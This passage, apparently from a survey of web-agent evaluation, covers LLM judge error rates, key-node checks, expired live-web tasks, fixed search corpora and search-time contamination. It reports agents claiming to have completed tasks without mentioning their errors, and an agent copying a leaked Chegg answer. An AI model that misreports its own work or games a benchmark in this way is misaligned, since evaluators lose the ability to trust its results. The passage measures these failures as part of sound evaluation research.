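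Such errors can change which agent ranks first. On WebArena, the experts passed 42.3% of the GPT-4o agent's runs and 33.3% of the runs by the agent using Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. The judge passed 50.0% and 52.6%, and the checking program passed 25.6% and 29.5%. Both ranked the weaker agent first, although the judge's pass rates were too high and the program's were too low.

A judge with high precision can still produce inaccurate success rates. When Xue and colleagues tested WebJudge on the same runs, the o4-mini version had a precision of 82.0%, compared with 73.7% for the GPT-4o version. But the o4-mini version missed so many successes that its success rates were off by 10.5 points on average, compared with 5.9 for the GPT-4o version.

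Judges that see only screenshots can also miss evidence that an agent found in the page's code. *RMSWeb* (2026) examines cases where such a judge wrongly failed an agent that read both screenshots and code. In about 42% of these cases, the evidence was only in the code. In another 37%, the judge did not fully read the screenshots, and in 21% its reasoning was wrong. The researchers then switched to a judge that also sees the code, which is fair to their agent but makes its scores harder to compare with earlier ones.

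In BrowserArena, Anupam and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two agents had done better on 25 tasks, or whether they had tied. It agreed with people only 68% of the time. Yuan and colleagues cite this often-quoted figure as evidence that marking on live sites is unreliable, but GPT-4o did not have to decide whether either agent had succeeded. When new groups of people compared the agents in the same way, their majority matched the original user's vote on only 63.2% of tasks, but on all of them once ties were excluded. The 68% figure therefore reflects the difficulty of agreeing on ties more than GPT-4o's ability to recognise a completed task.

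### Marking the steps every route must include

Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *WebCanvas*, tried to avoid judging the whole run by writing a check for each "key node", a state that an agent has to reach whatever route it takes. Their benchmark, Mind2Web-Live, has 542 tasks and 2,439 key nodes, an average of 4.5 per task.

One task asks for top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. An agent can reach the list of upcoming films from the home page or a search engine, and can filter by genre before or after sorting. Whichever route it takes, it must open the list, choose the adventure genre and sort by popularity, so these three steps are the key nodes.

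A check can examine the page's address, the element the agent used or the value it entered. Depending on the check, the text must match exactly, contain a required phrase or have the right meaning, as judged by a model. Pan and colleagues preferred to check addresses where possible, because an address often records the chosen filters and is more likely to survive a redesign than the position of a button.

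An agent completes a task only if it reaches every key node, but the score for individual nodes shows partial progress. The best agent in the main test, based on GPT-4, reached 48.8% of the nodes and completed 23.1% of the tasks.

The method depends on the task writer correctly identifying the necessary steps. In the film example, an agent that sorted by critics' scores might follow the words "top-rated" more closely than one that sorted by popularity, but it would miss the last node. Reaching every node also doesn't prove that the agent reported the right films. Many tasks don't suit the method, and Pan and colleagues dropped 142 of the 780 they considered because the instructions were ambiguous or the key nodes were too hard to define.

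### A stricter judge

The most thoroughly tested live-web judge of 2026 is the Universal Verifier, which Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, developed at Microsoft. It works as follows:

1. A model writes a list of success criteria from the task alone. It does not see the run at this stage, so it cannot fit the criteria to what the agent did.
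2. The model scores every screenshot against every criterion and selects the most relevant ones for each. A screenshot that matters for only one requirement is therefore less likely to be lost than in WebJudge.
3. The model scores the criteria from the agent's actions, then again with the screenshots, to find claims that the pages do not support. In one run this exposed an agent that had written the brand name Cardon as "Caron".
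4. A separate check looks for things the user did not ask for, such as an extra product in the basket.
5. The verifier gives a score for how well the agent worked and a separate verdict on whether the user got the result.

The two results in the last step help in scoring the blocked tasks from the previous section. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login page can get full marks for its work, even though the task still counts as a failure.

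The verifier's final verdict depends on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Such a user would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for adding a warranty to the order. Rosset and colleagues also assume that most users don't mind which site the agent uses unless they name one. For the original WebVoyager lasagna task, their verifier would therefore probably accept a recipe from any site, whereas Akkil and colleagues rewrote the task so that only a recipe from Allrecipes counts.

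Outside annotators marked 106 Online-Mind2Web runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model, and the team compared five judges with their labels:

| Judge | Model | Agreement | Kappa | Real successes failed | Real failures passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 48% | 0.13 | 12% | 60% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 74% | 0.36 | 18% | 28% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 64% | 0.26 | 12% | 40% |
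| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 74% | 0.31 | 29% | 26% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 0.58 | 31% | 8% |

Both older judges improved with a newer model, but the Universal Verifier, using the same model, still marked far fewer failed attempts as successes. However, it rejected almost a third of the real successes.

The figures imply that people passed only about one run in six, while WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o would have passed about two thirds. A judge that failed every run would have agreed with people about 83% of the time, so the verifier's kappa of 0.58 is a better guide than its 88% agreement. Pairs of human annotators had a kappa between 0.53 and 0.57.

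WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with human markers on 64% of these runs, compared with 85.7% in its developers' own test on the same benchmark. The two tests used different agents and different human markers, which was enough to change the result by more than 20 points. One study's agreement figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the same judge will work on another agent.

The annotators first judged each run without seeing the verifier's verdict, then again after reading its reasoning. Their agreement with the verifier, measured by kappa, rose from 0.39 to 0.63, and they changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues say that the verifier had found failures the annotators missed. Some annotators may also have deferred to a confident explanation, so their first verdicts are the fairer test of the verifier.

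The team also used the verifier to mark whole benchmarks again:

| Benchmark | Agent | Benchmark's own judge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% |

The true success rates probably lie between the two columns, because the verifier tends to reject real successes and the older judges tend to accept failures. On WebVoyager, GPT-5 leads Fara-7B by 16 points under the older judge and by 33 under the verifier, so the more lenient judge understated the difference between a strong agent and a weak one.

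### How judge errors change a score

Let *p* be the true success rate. Suppose the judge passes a share *a* of the real successes and a share *b* of the real failures. The reported success rate *q* is then

*q* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

If a judge passes 90% of successful runs (*a* = 0.90) and 20% of failed runs (*b* = 0.20), an agent with a true score of 60% gets 0.54 + 0.08, or 62%. An agent with a true score of 30% gets 0.27 + 0.14, or 41%. The first score is 2 points too high and the second is 11 points too high, so the gap between the agents shrinks from 30 points to 21. With this judge, the measured gap between any two agents is the true gap multiplied by *a* − *b*, or 0.7.

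With this judge, an agent that never succeeded would score 20% and a perfect one would score 90%. Scores are too high for agents whose true success rate is below about 67% and too low for agents above it. A strict judge scores most agents too low. With the Universal Verifier's rates on the 106 runs (*a* = 0.69 and *b* = 0.08), an agent with a true success rate of 60% would score about 45%.

A tester who knows *a* and *b* can work backwards:

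*p* = (*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

For the weaker agent above, (0.41 − 0.20) / 0.70 gives back the true 30%. But the correction can fail in several ways.

If *a* and *b* are equal, the judge passes successful and failed runs equally often, so its score contains no information about the agent and the formula divides by zero. If they are close, small errors in the reported score *q* become large errors in the corrected score *p*. When *a* − *b* = 0.2, an error of 3 points in *q* becomes an error of 15 points in *p*.

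A more common problem is that *a* and *b* change from one agent to another. The table of six agents above contains enough information to calculate them for WebJudge. For Operator, *a* is about 0.84 and *b* about 0.17, while for Browser Use they are about 0.76 and 0.05. A tester who measured the rates on Operator and applied them to Browser Use would adjust its score from 26% to 13%, moving it much further from the 30% that people had found.

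If the Universal Verifier's rates from the Fara-7B runs also held for GPT-5 on WebVoyager, GPT-5's 71.0% would correspond to an impossible true success rate of 103%. So either the verifier's rates are different on GPT-5's runs, or the estimates of *a* and *b* are too imprecise. The 106 Fara-7B runs contained only about 18 successes, so a single different verdict would change *a* by more than five points.

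Published error rates may also have the wrong denominator for this formula. *StructAgent* (2026) reports 4.7% false positives and 9.3% false negatives for a judge modelled on WebJudge, but these are shares of all 150 runs checked (7 and 14 runs). If 50 of the runs were real successes, the judge missed 28% of them and passed 7% of the failures. If 100 were real successes, both rates would be 14%.

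One easy check on *b* is to include tasks that no agent can complete. *Back to Basics* (2026) removed 107 WebVoyager tasks as outdated or impossible from the researchers' network. In an earlier run on the full set, the judge had passed the agent on 17 of them, or 16%. Some of these passes may be correct, because a task may have been possible after all, or the agent may deserve credit for correctly reporting that a page is gone. But a judge that passes many such runs needs closer checking.

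The safest method is to have people check a random sample of each agent's passes and failures. The tester can then estimate the true rate without *a* or *b* by adding the real successes among the passes to those among the failures. In the example with a reported score of 41%, people would find that about 66% of the passes were real and about 5% of the failures were actually successes. The estimate is again about 30% (0.41 × 0.66 + 0.59 × 0.05). Small samples make the estimate imprecise, but the method does not require the judge to make the same mistakes on every agent.

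*CUA-Universe* (2026) uses a similar sample to check its judge. Three annotators marked 480 runs that the judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected, without seeing its scores. After adjusting for how often the judge accepts runs, the researchers report 97.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.94. These results are much better than those of any live-web judge described here, but the runs came from the team's own environment of 16 applications.

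### When the tester can open the result

Some agent runs on real websites can be scored without a model as judge. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test of 52 tasks in Microsoft's web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents received only screenshots and worked with clicks and keystrokes. The files were in a real OneDrive folder that Artificial Analysis evidently controlled, so a program could open each saved file and check it item by item.

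In one illustrative task, the agent must fill in a missing total in an Excel spreadsheet. A scoring program checks that cell C5 shows 200 and that the other cells have not changed. It uses neither screenshots nor the agent's account of what it did. Microsoft can redesign the Excel toolbar without affecting the check, as long as the file format stays the same.

The best agents scored 98%. In 400 attempts, the agent finished but lost points, and in 349 of these it reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Agents lost many of the points by misreading values on the screen. Checking the files was useful because a judge working from the same screenshots could make the same mistake, or believe the agent's report.

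Access to the end state also helps when a model does the checking. *VeriCUA* (2026) tests a verifier that opens the application to look for evidence. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the verifier wrongly passed 13.9% of failed runs, compared with 27.9% for a judge that worked from images. However, the verifier gave no verdict on 22% of runs and recognised slightly fewer of the successes than the judge did (71.3% compared with 75.0%).

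A program can still misjudge a run if it checks for the wrong thing. For *SCALECUA* (2026), experts reviewed 160 runs scored by AI-written programs and agreed with the programs on 82.5% of them. WebJudge agreed with people at least as often in its developers' test.

Testers can always inspect the end state of a simulated site because they own its database. The sites that Yuan and colleagues generate can also display a code computed from everything the agent has done, which the agent returns as its answer. On the live web, testers can get similar access when a task leaves its result, such as a saved document, a sent email or a calendar entry, in an account they control. Someone still has to judge the screenshots when a task leaves nothing to inspect, such as reading pickup details on Apple's store or searching for flights.

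## Keeping tasks valid when the web changes

Even a perfect judge cannot give a fair mark if the task itself no longer works. An expired task is one that no agent can complete any more, or whose reference answer is no longer right, because the web has changed. Simulated sites avoid the problem because the tester decides when they change. Live sites change in several ways:

| Change | Example | Effect on the test |
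|---|---|---|
| A date passes | Find a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024 | Booking sites reject past dates, so every agent fails |
| A shop withdraws a product | Put a blue iPhone 12 Pro with 128 GB in the cart | Agents fail, or find a second-hand one that the judge may not accept |
| A page disappears | A site closes the section that held the answer | Agents fail unless the information survives elsewhere |
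| A fact changes | Find the men's 100-metre world record | After a new record, the stored answer is wrong |
| A site gets a new design | The button that a marking program looks for moves | The task still works, but the program may fail correct runs |

The hotel, phone and sprint examples are WebVoyager tasks, quoted by Akkil and colleagues and on the WebVoyager leaderboard (2026) maintained by Steel, a browser software vendor. Changed facts harm comparisons the most, because the test then rewards agents that give the outdated answer. GAIA uses lasting sources and fixed dates to prevent this, but shopping and travel tasks can rarely avoid change.

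### How quickly tasks expire

Pan and colleagues turned tasks from Mind2Web, the older benchmark of saved pages, into live ones. They tried 780 of its tasks on the real websites about a year after Mind2Web's release, and 96 (12%) no longer worked. They had already left out tasks that mentioned a date or time, so an ordinary mix of tasks would probably have expired faster.

Yuan and colleagues, crediting the Online-Mind2Web team, write that nearly half of Mind2Web's tasks were outdated within two years. At 12% a year, only about 23% would expire in that time. The dated tasks may explain part of the difference, and the two teams may also have defined "outdated" differently.

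Let *w* be an agent's success rate on the tasks that still work, and *e* the share that has expired. If the agent fails every expired task, then

score = *w* × (1 − *e*)

If 36 of 300 tasks have expired, *e* is 0.12. An agent that solves 80% of the 264 working tasks then scores 0.80 × 0.88, or 70.4%, and a perfect agent scores 88%. Strong agents lose more points than weak ones. The agent that solves 80% of the working tasks loses 9.6 points, while one that solves 30% loses only 3.6.

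If 12% of a benchmark's tasks have broken and count as failures, two agents tested on the same day keep their order, although a ten-point gap between them shrinks to 8.8 points. Agents tested a year apart can end up in the wrong order. An agent that scored 75% when every task worked would appear to beat a later agent that solves 80% of the working tasks, because the later agent scores only 70.4% overall.

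When tasks expire, the score drops less if the judge is lenient. The judge in *Back to Basics* passed the agent on 16% of the tasks that the researchers later removed as outdated or impossible. At that rate, passes on the 36 expired tasks would raise the score by about two points, to 72.3%.

*Back to Basics* also shows the effect of removing such tasks. The same agent scored 60.3% on all 643 WebVoyager tasks and 69.2% on the 536 that remained. On Online-Mind2Web, which is about a year newer, the researchers removed only 20 of 300 tasks, and the score rose from 25.7% to 26.1%. Some of the removed tasks were blocked from the researchers' network rather than expired, so a tester elsewhere might have kept them.

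### Finding and repairing expired tasks

Pan and colleagues built a system to catch expired tasks early. When an annotator first completes a task, the software records each action, including the element used, the value entered and the position on the screen. It later replays these actions on the live site and reports any step or check that no longer works. A person then reads the report and repairs the task.

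In three months they repaired 18 of the benchmark's 542 tasks, or 3.3%, which is about 13% a year. That rate is close to the 12% above, though a task that needs a repair has not always expired completely. Each repair took about half the human effort of the original annotation.

Replaying recorded clicks detects a missing button more easily than a changed fact, because the same clicks may still work and lead to a page with a new answer. It can also wrongly flag a task as broken when a redesign removes the recorded route but the task can still be completed another way. Xue and colleagues still consider this benchmark less reliable than they would like, because its checks on intermediate steps can stop working when a site changes.

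### Removing tasks

The easiest repair is to delete the tasks that no longer work. According to Akkil and colleagues, WebVoyager's creators have not actively maintained it, so each developer has edited the task list separately. The table combines Akkil and colleagues' audit with Steel's leaderboard and *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on an agent from the company H. The last column shows each score multiplied by the number of tasks.

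| Agent | Tasks used | What the developers changed | Reported score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 640 | Removed 3 | 82% | 525 |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Removed 8 as invalid and reworded others | 85.8% | 545 |
| Kura | 602 | Removed 41 as invalid or because of login problems | 87% | 524 |
| Surfer 2 | 590 | Used 53 fewer tasks and sent Google tasks to Bing | 97.1% | 573 |
| Browser Use | 588 | Removed 55 as impossible | 89.1% | 524 |
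| Project Mariner | Not stated | Removed "obsolete" tasks | 83.5% | Unknown |
| Operator | Not stated | Removed some tasks | 87% | Unknown |

Convergence, Kura and Browser Use report scores from 82% to 89%, but each solved about 525 tasks, so the seven-point spread could come entirely from the number of tasks each developer removed. The similar counts don't prove that the three agents are equally good, because the developers also ran them at different times and marked them differently.

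Whether a removal is fair depends on the task. Akkil and colleagues found that many of Browser Use's 55 "impossible" tasks were merely difficult. Skyvern's developers made some tasks easier by rewording them. One originally asked for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating, which can mean searching several pages of results. The new version required only 4.5 stars.

Developers can also unintentionally bias a score by looking for broken tasks only among their agent's failures. Every task they remove then raises the score, while broken tasks that the judge wrongly passed stay in. Testers can avoid this by checking every task before the run, or by having someone who has not seen the results decide which tasks to remove.

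### Changing the dates

More than 75 WebVoyager tasks, about 12% of the benchmark, contain fixed dates, and many of those dates have passed. Most developers replace them with future dates but do not explain how they chose the new ones. Agent-E's developers added eight months to each date.

The choice of new date affects how difficult the task is. On a site with a pop-up calendar, an agent may have to click once for every month between today and the booking date. An agent tested shortly before the new date therefore needs fewer clicks than one tested six months earlier.

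Akkil and colleagues write dates relative to the day of the test. Their version of the Bali task asks for a hotel stay from 20 to 24 days after the run, and a script fills in the actual dates. The agent always searches about three weeks ahead, although the dates may still fall in a holiday season when few rooms are left. The edit also changed the task slightly by lengthening the stay from three nights to four.

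### Keeping old scores comparable

Once a tester changes the task list, old scores no longer refer to the same set of tasks. Akkil and colleagues recommend formally removing from the benchmark any task that becomes impossible and updating all earlier scores. Updating the scores requires results for individual tasks, which many developers do not publish.

Suppose an agent solved 210 of 300 tasks last year, a score of 70%, and 36 of the 300 have since expired. If its records show that it solved 30 of the expired tasks, then it solved 180 of the remaining 264, and its revised score is 68.2%. That score can be compared with a new agent's score on the same 264 tasks. Without the records, the old agent's score on those tasks could be anywhere from 65.9% to 79.5%.

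When a paper reports scores for each website, later researchers can remove whole sites from its averages, though this is coarser than removing individual tasks. *PRO-CUA* (2026) leaves out WebVoyager's tasks on Google, GitHub and Allrecipes because those sites required human verification in May 2026. It also takes three competing agents' results from an earlier paper and recalculates their averages without GitHub and Allrecipes. This removes two differences between the lists of sites, but the remaining sites may also have changed between the two tests.

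Rewriting tasks makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. The 535 tasks in Akkil and colleagues' own version include harder replacements and stricter instructions, so scores on that version can't be matched to earlier results. This is reasonable for a new benchmark, but developers who use it need to retest older agents.

### Reading the sources again at marking time

Instead of updating stored answers, a tester can check each answer against the web when marking it. Perplexity's *WANDR* uses this method for research tasks that involve collecting many items with evidence for each. To judge by its name, one task asks for the former heads of research and development at drug companies. A run proceeds as follows:

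1. The agent receives the instructions and saves its results in files with a required format.
2. A marking program fetches the web pages that the agent submitted as evidence.
3. The program converts names to a standard form and removes duplicates, so that two spellings of one person's name do not count as two people.
4. A language model judges the results, in some tasks with marking criteria that the agent cannot see.

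If a task asks an agent to list the research heads of drug companies, a stored answer list goes out of date when one of them leaves. A grader that reads the pages the agent cites could accept the replacement's name, but this only checks whether the submitted names are right. To count the names the agent missed, a tester needs a complete list of current research heads, which also goes out of date.

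This kind of marking also depends on the web twice, once when the agent searches and again when the marking program checks its sources. A page may change in between, or may open for the agent but block the marking program. When the marking program fails to produce a valid score, WANDR records an error instead of a zero. Testers should also save the pages that the program reads, because marking the same answers a year later could give a different result.

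Cost is another limit, because each test requires paying for the agent, the page fetching and the judge. Perplexity warns that a full run across six providers can be very expensive. Its service fetches the pages for every agent, including Perplexity's own. If that service fails on some websites, agents that rely on those sites could lose points for correct answers.

*LiveWeb-IE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps the answers fixed while the pages change. The benchmark has 342 queries on 15 websites and tests systems that extract information from a given web page, such as every product name in a list. The system must open the live page during the test, so it has to cope with the current layout, but the stored answers are facts that should stay the same. One example in the paper is the result of the 2022 World Cup final.

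The sites were chosen partly for their stable content, their rules on automated access were checked, and their administrators were asked for permission. For each query, two people who had not written it then checked that the answer was correct and unlikely to change. Stable answers make marking easy and repeatable, but requiring them excludes current prices, available rooms and anything else that users look up because it changes.

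Some of LiveWeb-IE's answers may also be less stable than they appear. When a query asks for an image, the stored answer is the image file's web address. If a site reorganised its files, it could show the same picture at a new address, and a correct system would then seem wrong.

### Replacing live search with a fixed corpus

If the whole search takes place in stored documents, neither the evidence nor the search results change unless the tester changes them. BrowseComp-Plus, described earlier, does this for BrowseComp's questions. Chen, Ma and colleagues lost questions at each stage of building it:

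| Stage | Questions left | Why questions dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | 1,266 | |
| OpenAI's o3 searches for evidence | 1,142 | o3 gave badly formatted results or was too unsure to answer |
| A program downloads the cited pages | 1,005 | At least one page would not download, or o3 had invented its address |
| People check the evidence | 830 | Mostly because the documents did not support every clue |

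When evidence was missing, the annotators searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. Other annotators checked samples, and agreement averaged over 80%. The original annotators also labelled documents that contain the final answer, even if only indirectly. For a question about how many papers someone has published, a page listing their seven papers counts even though it never states the number.

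On average, each question has 6.1 evidence documents and about 76 distractors. The distractors often match one clue but not the others, so an agent cannot find the answer just by looking for the only document on the right subject.

With the documents fixed, Chen, Ma and colleagues tried two search tools with a range of models. BM25, a keyword tool, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a newer tool, converts queries and documents into lists of numbers and finds documents whose numbers are close to the query's, so it can match text with a similar meaning but different words.

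| Model | Accuracy, keyword tool | Accuracy, newer tool | Evidence found, keyword tool | Evidence found, newer tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 61.7% | 79.0% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 56.6% | 73.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7% | 42.9% | 35.5% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 22.8% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 23.0% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 16.4% | 36.9% |
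| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 21.3% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 3.1% | 7.8% |

All these models did better with the newer search tool, but by different amounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4 with keyword search but scored about seven or eight points below all three with the newer tool. Live-web tests that use different search engines might therefore rank these models differently, and the tester couldn't tell why.

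The search tool explained only part of the difference between agents. When Chen, Ma and colleagues entered each full question as a single query, the keyword tool's first five results contained 1.2% of the evidence. GPT-5 found 61.7% with the same tool by searching about 23 times per question, whereas Qwen3-32B averaged fewer than two searches. Much of GPT-5's success therefore came from writing better queries and continuing to search.

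In the main test, agents saw only the beginning of each document. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its accuracy with the newer tool rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. It answered 93.5% of questions correctly when given all the evidence at the start, so most of its errors came from failing to find the evidence rather than failing to understand it.

### Whether the corpus is large enough

The search engine in BrowseComp-Plus searches 100,195 documents, while one for the live web has to rank the right page above billions of others. To test whether the size difference matters, Chen, Ma and colleagues added pages from a large public web collection, which brought the total to 9,771,311. They describe this as roughly ten times the original size, but by their counts it is about 98 times.

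With the larger corpus and the newer search tool, accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% for Qwen3-32B and from 10.4% to 8.3% for Search-R1, a model trained to search. With keyword search, both improved slightly. Chen, Ma and colleagues conclude that the small corpus is adequate because the larger one does not change how the tools and agents compare. But they tested only two weak agents, which answered about one question in ten at best, so the experiment cannot show how much GPT-5's score would fall.

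Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* that a small, selected corpus removes much of what makes BrowseComp hard. Their alternative, BrowseComp-Wikipedia, has 232 questions derived from BrowseComp and an index of 25,587,229 documents from English Wikipedia. It has many more wrong pages that look plausible than a small corpus does, and anyone can obtain the material.

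The team tested a system that writes one detailed keyword query for each question without reading any search results. Its first 100 results contained 36.1% of the evidence, and its first ten contained 15.3%. It still found more of the evidence than agents that could search for up to 100 turns. These figures measure how much evidence a system finds, so they are not comparable with the accuracy scores on BrowseComp-Plus.

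Wikipedia has drawbacks as a substitute for the web. Language models are trained on much of it, so they may have memorized some of the answers or the facts that lead to them. The benchmark also leaves out questions that depend on a university page or a local newspaper. It has 232 questions, fewer than a fifth as many as BrowseComp, so each one is worth 0.43 percentage points.

Other researchers have moved BrowseComp-Plus questions to a much larger collection of web documents, and *CORE* uses this version. They kept a question only if an automatic check, a second agent and a person all confirmed that the new collection supported every step. Without these checks, an agent could fail because the collection lacked the evidence.

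Storing the documents does not entirely prevent tasks from expiring either. If a fact changes after the tester saves the documents, the stored answer still matches them, but a newer model may answer with the updated fact it learned in training. Telling the agent the date of the documents would reduce this problem.

### Keeping copies of websites from different years

A fixed corpus suits questions with a short answer, but an agent that has to operate a website needs working pages. TimeWarp, the set of old and new page designs described earlier, is one way to study redesigns without waiting for real sites to change. Ishmam and Marino recreated the designs from old pages in the Internet Archive. Each goal is run on all six versions, which gives 1,386 tasks.

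Some of the older designs put the search box at the bottom of the page or show long articles without a table of contents. A recent version adds pop-up advertisements and search suggestions.

Ishmam and Marino also found that redesigns can make training less useful, as agents that read the page's code became brittle after training on only one version. Recorded clicks from one version do not work on another, so for each task a model drafted and people refined a plan whose stages did not depend on any one version. A stronger agent then followed the plan on every version to produce recordings for training. After training on these recordings, Qwen-3 4B improved from 20.4% to 37.7%.

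Someone who maintains a live benchmark could keep a plan for each task, such as "search for the product, compare the ratings and open the best one." A plan like this can still work after a redesign that breaks a recording of the clicks. A capable agent could follow the plans before each test, and a person would need to check only the tasks where it failed.

### Realism, reproducibility and scale

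Yuan and colleagues argue in WebForge that existing benchmarks cannot be realistic, reproducible and large at the same time. Live sites are realistic but change, while hosted copies stay the same but lack much of the web's clutter. Both need a lot of human work. The benchmarks above mostly fit this description.

WebForge aims to keep tasks valid by generating a website for each one, using four AI agents in sequence. The first plans a task and its difficulty. The second builds a website for it with real data, and the third adds pop-ups, cookie notices and delays. The last follows the stored solution in a real browser and rejects any task it cannot complete within 50 actions. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed. Each site consists of files that a tester can open without an outside service, so the task stays valid when real websites change.

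This makes a stronger case for reproducibility and scale than for realism. The added pop-ups and delays make the sites less clean, but they are disturbances the designers thought of. Only testing the same agents on both WebForge and live sites can show whether scores on one predict scores on the other. The last agent's check also favours tasks that current AI agents can carry out when they know the solution.

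Other projects are also reducing the human work needed to build simulated sites. For *Back to Basics*, a coding agent built 65 linked websites from written specifications, and people reviewed and corrected them. This took six annotators about a month at eight hours a week each, or roughly 200 hours. Writing the 369 tasks took another three months, so good tasks may now be harder to produce than the sites.

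### Whether stored material is realistic enough

A test on saved pages is of little use if agents that do well on it do badly on the live web. Pan and colleagues compared the two on 40 Mind2Web tasks. On saved pages, MindAct, a model trained on the same dataset, chose the right action 44.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for GPT-4. On the live sites, MindAct reached 25.5% of the necessary steps and GPT-4 reached 41.1%. The two measures differ, and only the recorded route earned credit on the saved pages, which favoured a model trained to copy such routes. Still, a developer who looked only at the saved-page results would have chosen the agent that did worse on the live sites.

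Yang, Kim and colleagues found a smaller effect in systems that write reusable extraction rules for a website. The systems' average F1 score was over 15% lower on newer versions of the same sites than on old saved pages. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system extracted. A system's score on an old copy can therefore overstate how well it will do on the current site.

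For research questions, the evidence is more favourable to stored pages. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse et al., 2025) found that agents performed about as well with a frozen set of web pages as on the live web. *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria et al.) tested whether stored pages are also good enough for training. In its method, an AI agent uses a collection of documents to write questions and ways to check the answers. Software then predicts which searches another agent might make while answering, runs them once on the live web, and saves the pages.

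They trained one copy of a model with this simulated search and another with live search, then tested both on the live web:

| Training | Accuracy on the live web |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| Live search | 35.4% |
| Simulated search | 38.2% |

The copy trained on simulated search scored 2.8 points higher than the one trained on live search, though the difference could be due to chance. Simulated search cost about $18, compared with $4,548 for live search, and reduced the average wait for results from 186 seconds per run to 0.8.

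The quality of the stored pages seems to matter a lot. Earlier researchers often got worse results when they trained agents on ready-made collections, such as Wikipedia, than when they used live search. Chen, Faria and colleagues also got better results with their added web pages than with a fixed collection on the same questions. Their finding is therefore stronger evidence for a corpus built around the searches that agents are likely to make than for stored copies in general.

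A corpus that is good for training may be poor for testing. Agents trained with a weaker search tool later did better on the live web, apparently because they learned to keep searching. But a weaker tool lowers scores in a test, as the results on BrowseComp-Plus show. The training experiment compared two training methods by testing the agents on the live web, so it does not show that a score on simulated search would equal a score on live search.

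It provides even less evidence about operating websites. A search agent sends a query and receives text, which a stored collection can imitate closely. An agent that books a hotel must handle calendars, forms, pop-ups and pages that respond to its earlier actions. A simulated site can lack any of these, and an agent cannot learn to handle features it never encounters in training.

*Back to Basics* tests more directly whether training on simulated websites transfers to live ones. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on short simulated exercises, such as setting a filter or moving a slider, then tested it on live sites both alone and with a planner. The planner, a copy of the model that wasn't trained on the exercises, splits each task into short steps.

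| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, untrained | 45.5% | 17.9% |
| Model alone, trained | 32.8% | 8.6% |
| With a planner, untrained | 59.9% | 21.8% |
| With a planner, trained | 65.5% | 33.9% |

Training made the model worse when it worked alone, because it had practised single steps and often stopped too early on longer tasks. On new sites from the same simulated collection, its score only changed from 38.7% to 39.2%, so a developer who tested it only there would have missed the problem. The trained model did worse both on the live web and on WebArena-Lite, which uses simulated sites from another team.

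With the planner, training on simulated sites added 5.6 points on WebVoyager and 12.1 on Online-Mind2Web, so skills such as setting a filter can carry over to live sites. But the researchers did not train a matching agent on live sites, so their results cannot show whether simulated sites are as good for training as live ones.

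## Checking whether the agent found the benchmark's own answers

An agent searching the live web is meant to find the page that a question was based on, but it may also find the question itself, published with the answer. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this search-time contamination. An agent that copies the published answer gets the same mark as one that does the research. Researchers publish questions as datasets, quote them in papers, store them in code repositories and share logs of test runs, and other people copy this material to new addresses.

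*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent working on a medical exam question opened a page on the homework site Chegg that contained the answer. The agent abandoned its own reasoning and adopted that answer.

A model can also know an answer before the test starts because its training data included it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 warns that memorised answers can inflate scores and that removing them is "not an exact science". The model has these answers in every run, and a tester can look for them by removing the search tool. But search-time contamination depends on which pages one agent could reach during one run, so Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that a benchmark's creators cannot certify in advance that other people's scores will be free of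 it.

An agent tested on a simulated site with no internet connection can't look up answers online, but it may have memorised them. WebArena's tasks have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. The test software can also contain answers. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that the official example agent for TAU-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, came with a file of sample tasks taken from the test. They had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to discard the results.

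### How often agents meet leaked answers

Suppose an agent meets leaked answers on a share *c* of the questions. Let *u* be its accuracy on those questions, and *v* the accuracy it would have had on them without the leaks. The leaks then change its score by

*c* × (*u* − *v*)

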